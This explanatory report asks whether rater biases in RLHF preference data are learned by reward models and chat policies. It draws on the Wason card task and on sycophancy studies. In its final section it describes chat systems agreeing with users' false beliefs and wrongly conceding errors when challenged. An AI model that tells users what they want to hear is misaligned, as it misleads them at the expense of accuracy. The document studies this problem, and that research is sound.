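# Domain-specific biases in human preference data and whether reward models learn them

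## How a choice between two answers becomes a learned reward

Companies that build AI chat systems train them partly on people's judgements of their answers. A person, called a rater, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these choices, recorded as preference data, to give any answer a numerical score. Companies then train the chat system to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

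Raters judge some kinds of content better than others. Someone who immediately spots a broken promise may miss an error of the same logical form in an abstract rule, and someone who grades code strictly may be lenient with advice that flatters the person who asked for it. Random errors would do limited harm. But when raters err in the same direction within one kind of content, or domain, the reward model may learn to reward those errors as part of a good answer, and the chat system may learn to produce them.

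The question goes back to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an OpenAI essay by Irving and Askell (2019). They listed seven things that developers would need to know about people before training AI on human judgement, including which questions people answer well and whether skill at judging carries over from one domain to another. They thought the ability to weigh an argument might carry over, even though expertise often does not. Their main concern was debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner, but they thought most of the questions applied to any method that learns goals from people. Where people judge badly, developers could reword the question or train the system to admit that it does not know. Language models in 2019 could not hold a real debate, so they proposed experiments with people in every role.

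### From one comparison to a score

In an invented example, a user has promised her sister the car for the weekend but now wants it herself, and asks whether she may cancel. One answer reassures her that her own needs come first. The other points out that her sister has probably made plans, and suggests talking to her before deciding. A rater picks the second, franker answer.

Raters often also mark how much better the chosen answer is. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-step scale with no option for a tie. Training still reduces this rating to a choice of one answer over the other, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. A strong preference therefore counts the same as a weak one. Both answers may also be wrong, since the chosen one only has to be better than the other.

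To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Turned round, the score gap equals the log-odds of the choice:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

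Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula. Suppose 60 of 100 raters pick the frank answer. The probability of that set of choices is proportional to $P^{60}(1-P)^{40}$, which is largest at $P = 0.6$, so the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90–10 split gives about 2.2.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on score differences. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a test for bias has to compare scores rather than look at the score of a single answer.

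*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) notes that the usual pipeline collects one label per pair, so a hundred choices come from a hundred different pairs and the network has to learn what the winners have in common. If frank advice beats reassuring advice 60 times in 100 across many requests, and the answers are otherwise evenly matched, frankness adds about 0.41 to the reward. Any other feature that separates winners from losers adds its own amount in the same way, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, and the rater's own culture and psychology among the things that go into this one number. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the assumption that one number can hold all this to Bentham's attempt to weigh everything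 in life on a common scale. Some psychologists and economists doubt that people hold stable preferences at all.

The reward model now replaces the raters. The language model in training, called the policy, writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. How much a gap of 0.41 changes behaviour depends on the optimisation strength, which is how hard training pushes the policy toward high reward.

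Best-of-N involves no further training. It draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimization, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes as a one-stage alternative, adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula is optional, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), because a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. The right order is enough for best-of-N, but when training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, the size of the gaps between scores also matters, because the objective weighs reward against that distance.

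### Random and systematic error

If raters followed their instructions perfectly, they might pick the frank answer 60 times in 100. If a fifth of all labels are then reversed by accident, through tiredness or a slip of the mouse, 48 of those 60 choices remain and 8 of the other 40 become choices for the frank answer. The total falls to 56, and the reward gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24. With two fifths of the labels reversed, the gap is 0.08. It reaches zero only when half the labels are reversed, and its sign doesn't change before then.

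Mistakes can also all favor the same answer. If a quarter of the raters who ought to choose the frank answer avoid it out of discomfort, and nobody errs in the other direction, 45 in 100 choose it. The gap is then ln(0.45/0.55), or about −0.20, and the reward model scores the reassuring answer higher. Only 15 labels in 100 are wrong, fewer than with the accidental errors that only shrank the gap. More labels from the same raters would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

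Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, illustrate a smaller shift with assumed rather than measured figures. If a fifth of labels come from raters under emotional strain, and strain moves their choices by 15 percentage points, the overall share moves by 3 points. A pair that would have split evenly now splits 53 to 47, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12. Raters who share an employer, a schedule and exposure to upsetting material may also make correlated errors. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, a workforce of 1,000 provides as much information as 48 independent raters. This makes the shift harder to measure but does not reduce it.

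Wu measured the effect of random label errors on real reward models by training two networks, one of 86 million parameters and one of 2 billion, on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic, with between none and half of the labels swapped at random. The average score gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong in the smaller network and about 33% in the larger. The formula predicts 25% for nearly even pairs, so neither result is surprising. The damage barely showed in the standard check, accuracy on unseen pairs, which fell by only 0.9 percentage points in the smaller network when 10% of labels were swapped.

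Which labels were wrong also mattered. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score margins nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the widest left it largely intact. A bias is presumably also most likely to decide the choice when a pair is close. As the labels approached pure chance, the correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 to 0.39, so noise did not leave the reward model neutral.

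Systematic error is even harder to catch by measuring accuracy, which is how often the reward model agrees with comparisons that developers set aside for testing. If the raters share a bias, those comparisons contain it too, so a reward model that has learned the bias tends to score higher than one that has not.

### When a preference counts as a bias

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that labels record which answer won but not why. A label therefore doesn't show whether the rater made a mistake. A rater who picks the reassuring answer about the car may think the user needs comfort, in which case she has chosen well by her own standard. Or she may want the user to get sound advice and have mistaken a warm answer for a sound one.

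Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They split a person's behaviour into a reward function, which is what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into choices, errors included. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, so observing more behaviour does not help. They argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help either, because for every sensible account of a person there is another, about as simple, in which the person values the exact opposite and reliably fails to get it. To rule that account out, an observer has to assume something about what people value or how they go wrong that cannot be learned from behaviour alone. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), an earlier attempt to infer people's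 preferences together with their false beliefs and inconsistent planning, had the same problem on a small scale, since a few observed actions were often consistent with several sets of preferences.

Preference data record raters' behaviour, so judging whether they are biased requires a standard from outside the data. The obvious standard is the instructions given to the raters. A domain-specific bias is then a systematic departure from those instructions whose size or direction depends on the domain. If the instructions ask for raters' own taste in short poems, for example, votes that heavily favour rhyme are the information the developer wanted, not a bias.

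Some comparisons have a much firmer standard than others. If a user has stated something false, the facts determine which answer should win, and logic determines it for a reasoning puzzle. In other cases nobody knows the right verdict, but most people agree on what should not affect it. Irving and Askell cite a field experiment in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés, randomly assigning them White-sounding or African American-sounding names. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but the name affected who got one when it should not have. *From Constitutions to Control* uses the same approach to measure sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. It takes the difference between the ratings that identical text receives after the user has expressed liking or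 dislike for it. Comparisons of dialects, or of two wordings of one moral dilemma, can work in the same way.

Bias is harder to establish in personal advice, because two good advisers may disagree about the same question. Researchers have to rely on other people's judgment, or on what raters would say if they had unlimited time and full knowledge and had their own biases pointed out to them. Irving and Askell call this last standard reflective equilibrium, a term from philosophy, and warn that it may not be well defined for real people. This makes a finding of bias in advice weaker, however large the numbers are.

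### The three links of transfer

A bias in human judgement reaches a chat system by passing from raters to labels, then to the reward model, and then to the policy. This is called transfer, and transfer that strengthens the bias is called amplification. Each step needs its own evidence.

Most of the biases that might affect raters' labels come from psychology experiments, but a student solving a puzzle is in a different position from a paid rater who compares two AI answers with pages of instructions to hand. Evidence from labelling itself therefore matters most. Researchers can search existing preference data for a feature that wins more often than the quality of the answers warrants. These data are realistic, but quality is hard to hold constant. Researchers can also give raters matched pairs, meaning two answers that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. This isolates the feature,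 but the comparisons may be ones that no real user's prompt would produce.

When human labels and a reward model both favour a feature, the model did not necessarily learn that preference from the labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined surface features that had an average correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with those of people, so the models favoured features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. In the data behind *SEAL* (2024), the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that the human had rejected in 26% of pairs. It tended to do so where a separate language model, acting as a labeller, also disagreed with the humans. A plausible source of this agreement between two independently trained networks is the base model, the language model as it stood before that training.

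Matched pairs can show that a reward model has a bias, but not where the bias came from. To show that the labels caused it, researchers have to train two reward models from the same base model, one on labels with the suspected bias and one on labels without it, and compare their scores. A correlation between biased labels and a biased reward model is weaker evidence, but still useful.

To test whether the reward model passes a bias to the policy, researchers can compare the policy's answers to prompts from the relevant domain before and after training. A rise in the feature suggests a link, but earlier stages of training can produce the same habit. The evidence is much stronger if the rise grows with optimisation strength and disappears when a corrected reward model is used instead. Wu ran a small test of this link using best-of-N selection, on 200 prompts with up to 64 candidate answers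 each. A reward model trained with half its labels swapped picked answers that a clean reward model scored no higher than random picks, even as its own scores rose steadily with N. This shows that a corrupted reward makes selection worse, but it does not settle what happens over a long training run, where the policy itself changes.

Direct preference optimization combines reward learning and policy training in one step, so a study of it can only compare labels with policies. A complete case would trace one bias from a group of raters to the policy trained on their choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk trace a bias all the way through, but only in a theoretical example with illustrative numbers.

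### Human preference data in 2026

Human choices are now one of several sources of reward, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) groups into human feedback, automatically checked rewards and rubrics. An automatic check compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs a program against tests. A rubric is a list of written criteria that a language model applies to each answer. In AI feedback, which overlaps with rubrics, a language model compares answers in place of a human rater. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) says that reward models built on preferences apply broadly but can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. Rubrics can be used for open-ended tasks but depend heavily on the model that applies them. According to *From Constitutions to Control*, they also offer some protection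 against biased labels, because a reward model has less capacity to learn a bias that depends on information outside the rubric.

Recent recipes from the chip maker NVIDIA combine these sources. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the main stage of reinforcement learning uses 21 training environments, including mathematics, code, safety and chat. Most rewards are checkable, but some instruction-following tasks use a fixed rubric. A final stage uses only human feedback to improve instruction following, robustness and general interaction quality. Its reward model learned from newer human data and two public collections of human comparisons, HelpSteer3 and part of a set from the Arena website. It also follows written principles on subjects such as safety. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which covers the successor, describes a separate "alignment teacher", trained mainly by RLHF with newly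 collected preference data and scored on the average of several rubrics. The final model then learns from this teacher and from specialists in reasoning, software tasks and vision.

These recipes therefore now use human judgement mostly for conversation and other tasks that no program can check. A standard for bias is also hardest to find in those domains.

Other teams collect no human judgements of their own. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), "RLHF" means training against Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model. The recipe uses prompts from HH-RLHF but not its human labels. If a widely used public reward model has a bias, every policy trained against it is exposed to that bias. Cost is one reason teams use public reward models. Lambert's example of a smaller data contract costs about half a million US dollars over six weeks.

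It is unknown how much human preference data the leading companies use for their latest models, or how they balance it with AI feedback. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them; NVIDIA's HelpSteer sets are the largest recent human collections released for models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque topics.

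Companies also usually keep their instructions to raters private, although any claim of bias has to be judged against those instructions. OpenAI released the instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert keeps a copy online. Outside researchers mostly work with public comparisons and open reward models, and have to infer from these what happens in the systems most people use.

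## Rules about social obligations in the four-card task

Most of the evidence that people reason better about broken obligations than about abstract rules comes from a four-card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. On the usual reading of the puzzle, the right answer follows from logic alone, so a wrong choice is a mistake regardless of the person's values.

### The puzzle and who solves it

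In Wason's abstract version, every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Four cards on a table show D, K, 3 and 7. The rule is that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to name exactly the cards one must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

The rule is false only if a card has a D on one side and a number other than 3 on the other. The correct choice is therefore the D, which might have the wrong number behind it, and the 7, which might have a D behind it. The K and the 3 don't need checking, because the rule applies only to Ds and allows other letters to share a card with a 3. Most people choose the D alone, or the D and the 3. In logical notation, the rule is "if p then q", the correct cards are p and not-q, and people usually miss not-q.

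In another version of the task, a police officer in a bar is enforcing the rule that anyone who drinks beer must be over 21. Each card stands for one customer, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the four cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16. The officer needs to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, but not the other two cards, because cola drinkers may be any age and 25-year-olds may drink either. The correct cards, beer (p) and 16 (not-q), have the same logical positions as D and 7, but most people find them in this version.

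After four experiments with a total of 128 students, Wason and Shapiro (1971) wrote in *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem* that hardly anyone solves the abstract version. Richard Griggs and James Cox of the University of Florida tried the drinking-age version in 1982, and 75% of people solved it, according to the science magazine Nautilus. Cheng and Holyoak (1985), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas*, and Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, each compared both kinds of rule within one experiment. The table gives the share of students who chose exactly p and not-q.

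| Experiment | Deontic rule | Solved | Comparison rule | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Holyoak, 2 | Permission stated without any content | 61% | Letters and numbers | 19% |
| Cheng and Holyoak, 3 | Vaccination and drinking age | 62% | Arbitrary rules about cards and birds | 11% |
| Cosmides, 1 | Unfamiliar law about a benefit | 75% | Unfamiliar descriptive rule | 21% |
| Cosmides, 2 | Unfamiliar private bargain | 71% | Unfamiliar descriptive rule | 25% |

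Each experiment had only 24 to 52 students, all from the University of Michigan or Harvard. But the gaps were between 42 and 54 percentage points, far too large to be due to chance. Psychologists have mostly argued about what causes them.

### Why obligations might be easier

Familiarity is the obvious explanation, since most people know about drinking ages. Someone who has seen or heard of a teenager being caught with beer can remember the violation instead of working it out. A postal rule seemed to support this. In 1972, 81% of British students solved a version about whether sealed letters carried a fivepenny stamp, while 15% of the same students solved the card version. The postal rule later did not help American students. In Britain, it helped older people who remembered a similar regulation, but not younger people who were less familiar with it.

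Cheng and Holyoak doubted that memory was enough to explain why some rules made the task easier. Rules about familiar foods, such as "If I eat haddock, then I drink gin", had failed to help in four experiments. A rule about which shop receipts a manager must initial had helped reliably, though few students could have seen anyone break it. They therefore tested the postal rule in Michigan, where no such rule had existed, and in Hong Kong, where a similar one had applied until about six months earlier. The Hong Kong students did better when the rule was given without a reason. When the researchers explained that sealed letters count as personal mail and cost more to send, the Michigan students did about as well as the Hong Kong students.

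Their explanation was that people carry a general "permission schema", a set of four linked rules for situations in which an action has a precondition:

1. If someone takes the action, the precondition must hold.
2. If nobody takes the action, the precondition need not hold.
3. If the precondition holds, the action is allowed.
4. If the precondition does not hold, the action is forbidden.

Rule 4 directly identifies the card that people miss in the abstract version. Someone who thinks "under 21, so no beer" doesn't need to derive this from "beer, so over 21". Rules 2 and 3 explain why people don't turn over the cards for the cola drinker and the 25-year-old. Holyoak and Cheng (1995) described such schemas as knowledge of the regulations that people in authority make to constrain others' choices.

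The best evidence for the schema is the permission problem without content, whose rule was only that to take "action A" one must first satisfy "precondition P", with no drink or stamp to remember. The card rule in the same experiment also contained the word "must", and a further experiment found that adding or removing "must" in a card rule made no difference. But Cosmides pointed out that only the permission problem put the reader in the role of an authority, and only it stated its rule twice in different words. Noveck and O'Brien (1996), in *To What Extent Do Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas Affect Performance*, also described the permission problem as relatively rich in extraneous features. Some of the 42-point gap may therefore come from clearer instructions.

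Cosmides had a narrower explanation. Cosmides and Tooby (2015) define social exchange as one party giving a benefit on condition that the other gives one in return. She argued that such cooperation can only evolve among creatures that can detect cheats, so people should have a specialized ability to notice anyone who has taken a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. To rule out memory as an explanation, she used invented cultures and a rule that any man who eats cassava root must have a facial tattoo. In one story, cassava root was a rationed benefit and the tattoo was the requirement for it. In another, the rule was a description, since men with tattoos lived in a different place from men without and might just be eating what was available there. The wording of the rule was identical, but 75% chose p and not-q after the rationing story and 21% after the descriptive one. For a familiar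 descriptive rule about travel, the figure was 46%.

She then reversed the rule: "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." The possible cheats are still the man eating cassava root and the man without a tattoo, but those cards are now q and not-p, which is the wrong answer in logic. Two thirds of the students chose them, and only one student in 24 chose the logically correct pair. When the rule was a private bargain instead of a law, 75% chose the possible cheats and nobody chose the logically correct pair. Outside these reversed bargains, hardly anyone chose q and not-p. So the students were looking for rule-breakers, and the obligation had not made them more logical. Looking for rule-breakers happens to give the logical answer when the rule is worded the usual way.

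The permission schema also predicts these choices, however. "If he has a tattoo, he eats cassava root" reads naturally as Rule 3 of the schema, and anyone who has Rule 3 also has Rules 1 and 4, which lead to choosing the cards for the man who is eating and the man without a tattoo. The reversed rule is strong evidence against pure logic and memory, but it does not distinguish between the other two theories.

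Precautions come closer to separating these explanations, because a rule such as "if you do something dangerous, take this precaution" involves no exchange. People do well on these too, so cheat detection cannot explain the whole deontic advantage. *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (Furbach and Schon, 2014) describes a patient, R.M., who after a brain injury was about as good as other people at abstract problems and at precautions (70% correct) but 31 points worse at social contracts. A single schema for all regulations would not predict this result, which suggests separate mechanisms for precautions and social contracts, though it comes from only one patient.

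Relevance theory, which is about how listeners work out what a speaker means, offers an explanation that does not assume a special mental mechanism for reasoning about obligations. People check whatever the context makes worth checking. A drinking law exists to stop under-age drinking, so the case that breaks the rule comes to mind first, whereas people have little reason to care about a D without a 3. On this view, a descriptive rule should also become easy if the story makes its exceptions interesting. The travel rule that Wason and Shapiro used, which involved no obligation, is a possible example. An experimenter stated that every time she went to Manchester she travelled by car, and 10 of 16 students chose the right cards to test her claim, compared with 2 of 16 with letters and numbers. But later studies with travel rules often found a small effect or none. According to Cheng and Holyoak,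 telling people to look for violations does not help with arbitrary rules, so relevance has to come from the situation rather than the instruction.

It is also possible that the two versions are different tasks. In the abstract version, people decide whether a statement about some cards is true. In the bar version, a 16-year-old with a beer breaks the law without making it false. Furbach and Schon show that this difference matters in formal logic. They write the descriptive rule as "if P, then Q" and the deontic one as "if P, then it ought to be that Q". "If D, then 3" implies that a card without a 3 has no D. But "if D, then there ought to be a 3" does not imply that a card without a 3 ought to have no D, so they had to add that as a separate norm before their theorem prover could solve the puzzle. If people find the deontic version easier because it is a different question, the gap is not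 evidence of faulty reasoning about one logical form. This cannot be the entire explanation, since Cosmides asked her students to look for violations in every problem, including the descriptive ones, and still found a gap of about 50 points.

These theories differ on which rater judgements are likely to be unreliable. If Cosmides is right, raters should be especially good at judging answers about unpaid debts and broken bargains. The permission schema extends this advantage to regulations in general, and relevance theory extends it to any situation where a reader would care about the exception, even if no one has an obligation. All the theories except the different-task view imply that raters will be weak on claims like "every customer who complains gets a refund". Testing that claim requires checking the customers who complained and those who got no refund. An answer that suggests checking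 the customers who did get refunds makes the usual mistake.

### Language models on the same puzzle

*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 160 such problems. Half had deontic rules, such as "If the lamp is on, then the visitor must enter the room", and half had descriptive ones, such as "If a number is prime, then the opposite side has a lowercase letter." A model had to name both correct cards and no others. Choosing at random among the 16 possible sets of cards would succeed 6% of the time. The study tested all nine models with and without worked examples, and also tried prompting the five without built-in reasoning to think step by step.

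Accuracy was higher on deontic rules than on descriptive ones in all 23 combinations of model and prompt, by an average of 27 percentage points. The smallest gap was 5 points, for Gemma 3 4B, which solved 17.5% of the deontic problems and 12.5% of the descriptive ones. The largest was 45 points, for Qwen3 14B, which solved 97.5% and 52.5%. The paper's text gives the maximum as 41.2 points, but its table includes the 45-point gap. When models were given no examples, gpt-oss-120b did best on the deontic problems, solving all of them and 70% of the descriptive ones.

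They also asked what kind of mistake the models made. Wason had attributed people's choice of D and 3 to confirmation bias, meaning that they look for cases that fit the rule. Later psychologists preferred matching bias, a tendency to pick whatever the rule mentions. A negated rule can distinguish the two explanations. Under "if there is a D, there is not a 3", the 3 could break the rule, so someone looking for confirmation should no longer pick it, though someone matching words still should. People tend to pick it, which suggests they get the negated rule right by matching words rather than by reasoning correctly.

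The smaller gpt-oss model, with 20 billion parameters, did something similar on deontic rules. When the rule said someone must do something, the model chose the card that could reveal a violation in 55% of problems and the confirming card in 45%. When the rule said someone must not do something, the card that could reveal a violation also repeated the rule's words, and the model chose it 95% of the time. Confirmation bias would have kept the confirming card popular in both cases, but its share fell to 5%. Most of the other models' errors also looked more like matching than confirmation bias.

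The best models resemble people less than they first appear to. Three of the four reasoning models made almost no errors on deontic rules, so there were few errors to classify. On descriptive rules, Abe and colleagues note that the cards the reasoning models wrongly chose went against matching bias. People usually fail by leaving out the not-q card, whereas gpt-oss-120b left out a required card in only about 5% of descriptive problems. Most of its 30% failure rate therefore came from turning over unnecessary cards.

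The wording of the problems may explain some of these extra cards. In the published sample problem, the rule is that if a symbol is a spiral, the opposite side is a primary colour, and the cards show a spiral, a triangle, red and green. The problem does not specify that every card has a shape on one side and a colour on the other, so the triangle could have a spiral on its back, which would break the rule. A careful solver would therefore turn over the spiral, the triangle and the green card, and get no credit.

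The published results fit this reading fairly well. Without examples, gpt-oss-120b turned the equivalent of the triangle in 40% of descriptive problems with no negation. When the rule was that the opposite side is *not* of a certain kind, a triangle could no longer break the rule, and the model never turned it. The other three reasoning models showed the same pattern (25% against 5%, 25% against 0% and 10% against 5%), though the fit is looser for rules that begin with a negation. Rules about lamps and visitors are much less likely to cause this confusion, because each card clearly describes one occasion. Part of the gap between deontic and descriptive accuracy may therefore arise because the descriptive puzzle is incomplete.

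The comparison is also flawed because Abe and colleagues define their descriptive rules as arbitrary pairings with no commonsense connection, whereas the deontic rules describe situations that a reader can picture. Some of the deontic advantage could come from content that is familiar or merely coherent, as familiar content helped students with the Manchester rule in 1971. A fair test would need equally coherent descriptive rules, such as ones about lamps and visitors.

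Seals and Shalin (2023), in *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models*, did vary familiarity separately. They used 350 matched problems, with familiar and unfamiliar versions of both social and non-social rules. Their four main models were much weaker, with about 7 billion parameters each, and solved roughly 30% of the social problems, compared with 17% for guessing and about 70% for people. Even so, the odds of a correct answer on a realistic non-social rule were only a third of those on a social one, and familiarity made no detectable difference. When the researchers swapped the two halves of a social rule, the models did much worse, as Cosmides's students had when their answers were judged by logic. This is better evidence than the newer study provides that something about social rules matters apart from familiarity, though results from models that scored close to chance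 may not reveal much about current ones.

Neither study shows that human preferences caused the advantage. Abe and colleagues tested instruction-tuned and reasoning models but not the same models before preference training, and they leave open whether the cause is the architecture, the training text or exposure to the puzzle. The puzzle has been in textbooks for decades, usually alongside the drinking-age version. Seals and Shalin found no significant difference in the pattern between their four models, including BLOOM, which was trained on a large multilingual collection of text and not on raters' choices. This suggests the advantage can arise in pretraining.

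### From solving the puzzle to rating answers

A rater who compares two answers judges solutions that somebody else has proposed, while a student doing the four-card task has to find the solution. An experiment by Wason and Shapiro suggests how much this difference might help. Twelve students turned over 24 cards one at a time and judged whether each made a rule true, made it false or was irrelevant to it. They could see both sides, the experimenter corrected certain mistakes, and nearly all of their judgements were right. When they were then given the usual task with four of those cards and the same rule, only 2 of the 12 solved it. In another group, students had to imagine what might be on the back of each card, and 5 of 12 solved the task, though with so few people the difference could be chance.

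People can recognize a broken rule and still not know where to look for one. Wason and Shapiro suggested that the difficulty may lie in thinking of the possibilities rather than in recognizing the correct solution. If so, a rater's choice should depend a good deal on whether the answers are explained. A rater who sees only "D and 3" and "D and 7" has to solve the puzzle herself, and she may well pick the wrong answer. If the correct answer adds that the 7 could have a D behind it, which would break the rule, she only has to judge one card with both sides described, and students were very good at that. Current chat systems usually explain their answers, so the gap between domains may be smaller among raters than among students. But a wrong answer can also come with a fluent explanation, and we can't tell from the card experiments how often raters would prefer it.

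Training raters in logic may not help much. Cheng and Holyoak report that purely formal instruction was largely ineffective in a related study, while teaching people about obligations improved their performance on rules they could read as obligations. It might help more to reword an abstract question as one about compliance, which is in line with Irving and Askell's suggestion about rewording.

How much would a remaining gap matter to a reward model? Suppose, with invented figures, that raters choose the correct answer 90% of the time when a question concerns an obligation and 60% of the time when it concerns an abstract rule. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the fitted score gaps between correct and incorrect answers are

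$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.20 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

The reward model prefers the correct answer in both domains, but much less strongly for abstract rules. This difference would hardly affect best-of-N selection, but it would affect reinforcement learning. The ideal policy's odds of answering correctly are the initial policy's odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the score gap and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the initial policy. With $\beta = 0.5$, a policy that starts at 50% correct in both domains would reach about 99% on obligations and 69% on abstract rules.

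If only 10% of raters choose the correct answer, the gap becomes negative, at ln(0.1/0.9) or −2.20, and the same policy would fall from 50% correct to about 1%. Best-of-N would also select the mistake. A figure of 10% could be realistic for this puzzle, since fewer than 10% of students typically solve the abstract version alone. In Cosmides's two experiments with reversed bargains, 4% of participants made the logically correct choice in one and none did in the other. If raters did no better when comparing two bare answers, their labels would teach a reward model to prefer the wrong cards.

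If raters keep choosing "D and 3", the preferred answers tend to repeat the words of the question. The reward model might also learn to favour this repetition, which is simpler to learn than bad logic. It would then favour such answers elsewhere, including in questions with a negation, where the repeated words happen to be correct. Testing only problems without negations could not distinguish a preference for repetition from a failure to understand conditional rules.

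Developers can check answers to a puzzle like this one automatically, but questions about refunds or tenancy agreements seldom come with an answer key.

### Following one set of problems from raters to policy

Neither Abe and colleagues nor Seals and Shalin tested a reward model. To test one, researchers would have to use the same problems at all four stages, and they should first separate the effect of obligation from that of meaningful content. One set of problems could use the rule "If the lamp is on, the visitor must enter the room", and a matching set the claim "Whenever the lamp is on, the visitor enters the room". Two more sets would pair a rule with a claim in the same way, but about arbitrary shapes and colours. In every problem, the researchers should explain what both sides of the cards record and ask for the cases that could break the rule. Half the rules should contain a negation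 in the second clause, so that repeating the rule's words sometimes gives the right answer and sometimes the wrong one. Each problem would come with one correct and one incorrect answer of the same length and style.

Raters would solve some problems alone and compare the two answers on others, with and without explanations. The order needs to be random because solving one kind of problem may affect how raters do on the next. In Cheng and Holyoak's second experiment, 39% of participants solved the card problem when it came after the permission problem and 19% solved it when it came first, although the effect of order was not statistically significant.

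Label accuracy needs to be measured separately from rater accuracy, since developers may combine several raters' votes. Voting makes labels more accurate than individual raters if most raters are right, but less accurate if most are wrong. With the invented accuracies above and three independent raters per pair, a majority vote would be right 97% of the time on obligations and 65% on abstract rules. If each rater were right only 10% of the time, the majority would be right less than 3% of the time.

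Researchers would then train two reward models from the same base model, one on the raters' individual choices and the other on the logically correct labels, with enough of those labels reversed at random to match the raters' overall error rate. With accuracies of 90% and 60% and equal numbers of each kind of problem, that means reversing 25% of the labels in both domains. The two datasets would be equally noisy overall, but only in the first would the noise depend on the domain. On new problems, full transfer would give the first model score gaps of about 2.20 and 0.41, a difference of 1.79 between domains. The second model should have a gap of about 1.10 in both, unless the base model is already biased.

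Finally, researchers would train a separate policy against each reward model, at several optimisation strengths, and test it on new problems before and after training. If the raters' bias passes through the reward model to the policy, the policy trained against the raters' reward model should improve less on abstract rules than on obligations, and the other policy should not show the same imbalance.

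The clearest evidence against transfer would be a large difference between domains in the raters' labels with no corresponding difference between the two reward models. If both reward models favoured correct answers about obligations by the same extra margin, that margin would have come from the base model, not the raters. If the reward models differed but the policies did not, the bias would not have spread from the reward models to the policies. If raters were equally accurate in both domains when shown two explained answers, the labels would contain no bias for the reward models to learn, however badly students do on the card task.

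## Agreement with a false belief the user has stated

A rater who prefers an answer that agrees with a user's false belief has made a factual mistake. Researchers have looked for a bias towards such answers in real preference data, reward models and trained chat systems, so the evidence is much better here than for the four-card task.

### What raters and an early reward model preferred

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first tested five chat systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found that all five tended to agree with what the user seemed to believe. When the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user doubted its answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The developers of all five systems had used human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in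 the human preference labels.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, polite or assertive. Two of the features concerned how well an answer matched the user's preferences, biases and beliefs, either stated or implied. A logistic regression then predicted the raters' choices from these judgements. It works like the Bradley–Terry model, with a weighted sum of the features as the score. It predicted the raters' choices correctly on 71.3% of unseen pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

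Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthful answers were also preferred more often. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so the split between two answers that were otherwise alike would be at most about 56 to 44, a reward gap of 0.24.

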